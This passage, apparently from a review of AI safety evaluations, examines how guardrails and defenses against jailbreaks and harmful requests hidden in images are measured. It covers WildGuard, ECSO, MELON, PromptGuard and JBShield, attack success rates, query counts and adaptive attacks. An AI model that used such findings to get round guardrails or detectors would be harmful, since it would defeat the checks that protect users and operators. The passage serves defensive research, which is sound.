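The researchers tested one text guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two models that accept text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests, which the attacks disguised or placed in a picture. The researchers changed what the guardrail could read between tests.

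| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

For example, with 28 blocks and 34 model refusals, the share is 28/62, or 45%. A results table could use the same words for all three tests.

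The 99% comes from a test in which the guardrail reads the undisguised request, which a deployed guardrail never receives. A stronger attack wouldn't expose this mistake, because the guardrail in the test would still read the plain version and block it, however well the attacker disguised the request.

The same mistake inflated results for another defense, ECSO, which re-checks the model's answers. Its largest measured benefit was a 63-point reduction in attack success. When Zhang and colleagues gave ECSO only what the attacker had sent, the reduction shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. They trace the problem to evaluation code that stores one version of each prompt instead of storing the attack and the underlying request separately. Four other code releases they audited had the same flaw, so even a careful researcher could repeat the mistake by following the original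 code.

The 0% result describes a real weakness, because a text-only guardrail doesn't receive pictures and passed harmless and harmful ones alike. The complete system could still look safe if the model itself refused. In front of one model, a guardrail that reads images and a text-only one gave 100 and 91 refusals per 100 requests. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of its system's refusals, while the model produced all of them in the text-only system. With a more compliant model, attack success on requests in pictures was 60% with no guardrail, about the same with either of two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

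These shares show which component refused, but they don't measure how much harm each one prevented. The model might refuse many of the same requests without the guardrail, so evaluators have to run it that way to measure what the guardrail adds. The team chose this analysis after collecting the first data, but then registered its predictions and confirmed them on 20 new tests.

### The case for raising the attacker's costs

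As with image classifiers, a defense can be useful to a company even if it stops only attackers with little skill or patience. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, calling filters limited but useful because they are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks.

Some of their contest results support the defenders. With MELON in place, the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, so a defense that somebody eventually beats can still stop most attempts. But against one setting of GPT-5, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, and with PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter shouldn't make attacks easier, so differences between the people who tried each challenge probably explain some of these changes, including some of the decreases.

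The search gives a more consistent measure of the attacker's effort. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries with no defense and between 14 and 46 with one. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, it needed a median of 58. Changing the model therefore raised the number of queries more than adding any of the seven defenses to Gemini did. A few dozen queries is a small obstacle unless the operator limits attempts, and an attacker who can set up a copy of the system can practice on it without that limit.

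Lack of expertise can be a larger obstacle. Li and colleagues also attacked a model from which its developers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Their testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the team dropped the time limit. The testers still succeeded less often than they did on general harmful requests. Removing the knowledge may have protected against people without that training, but we can't tell from this experiment how a trained biologist would do.

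As in the example of the spammer and the identity check, making attacks harder helps much less if the attacker needs only one success. It also helps less if the attacker can publish a working attack for others to copy.

A developer who makes this case still has to say which attackers the figure covers. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reuse fixed sets of known attacks. Results from such an evaluation cover only those attacks.

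Derya and Sunar's 2026 evaluation of their own defense gives readers more information. They first attacked JBShield, a detector whose designers had reported 0% attack success in some settings, even against an attack adapted to it. Derya and Sunar adapted their attack differently and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then proposed a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Because they report the attacker's knowledge, the success rate and the computation required, outsiders know what they would have to beat. However, the results still come from attacks by the defense's own designers, and even a 40-fold increase in computation failed to protect ME-Net.
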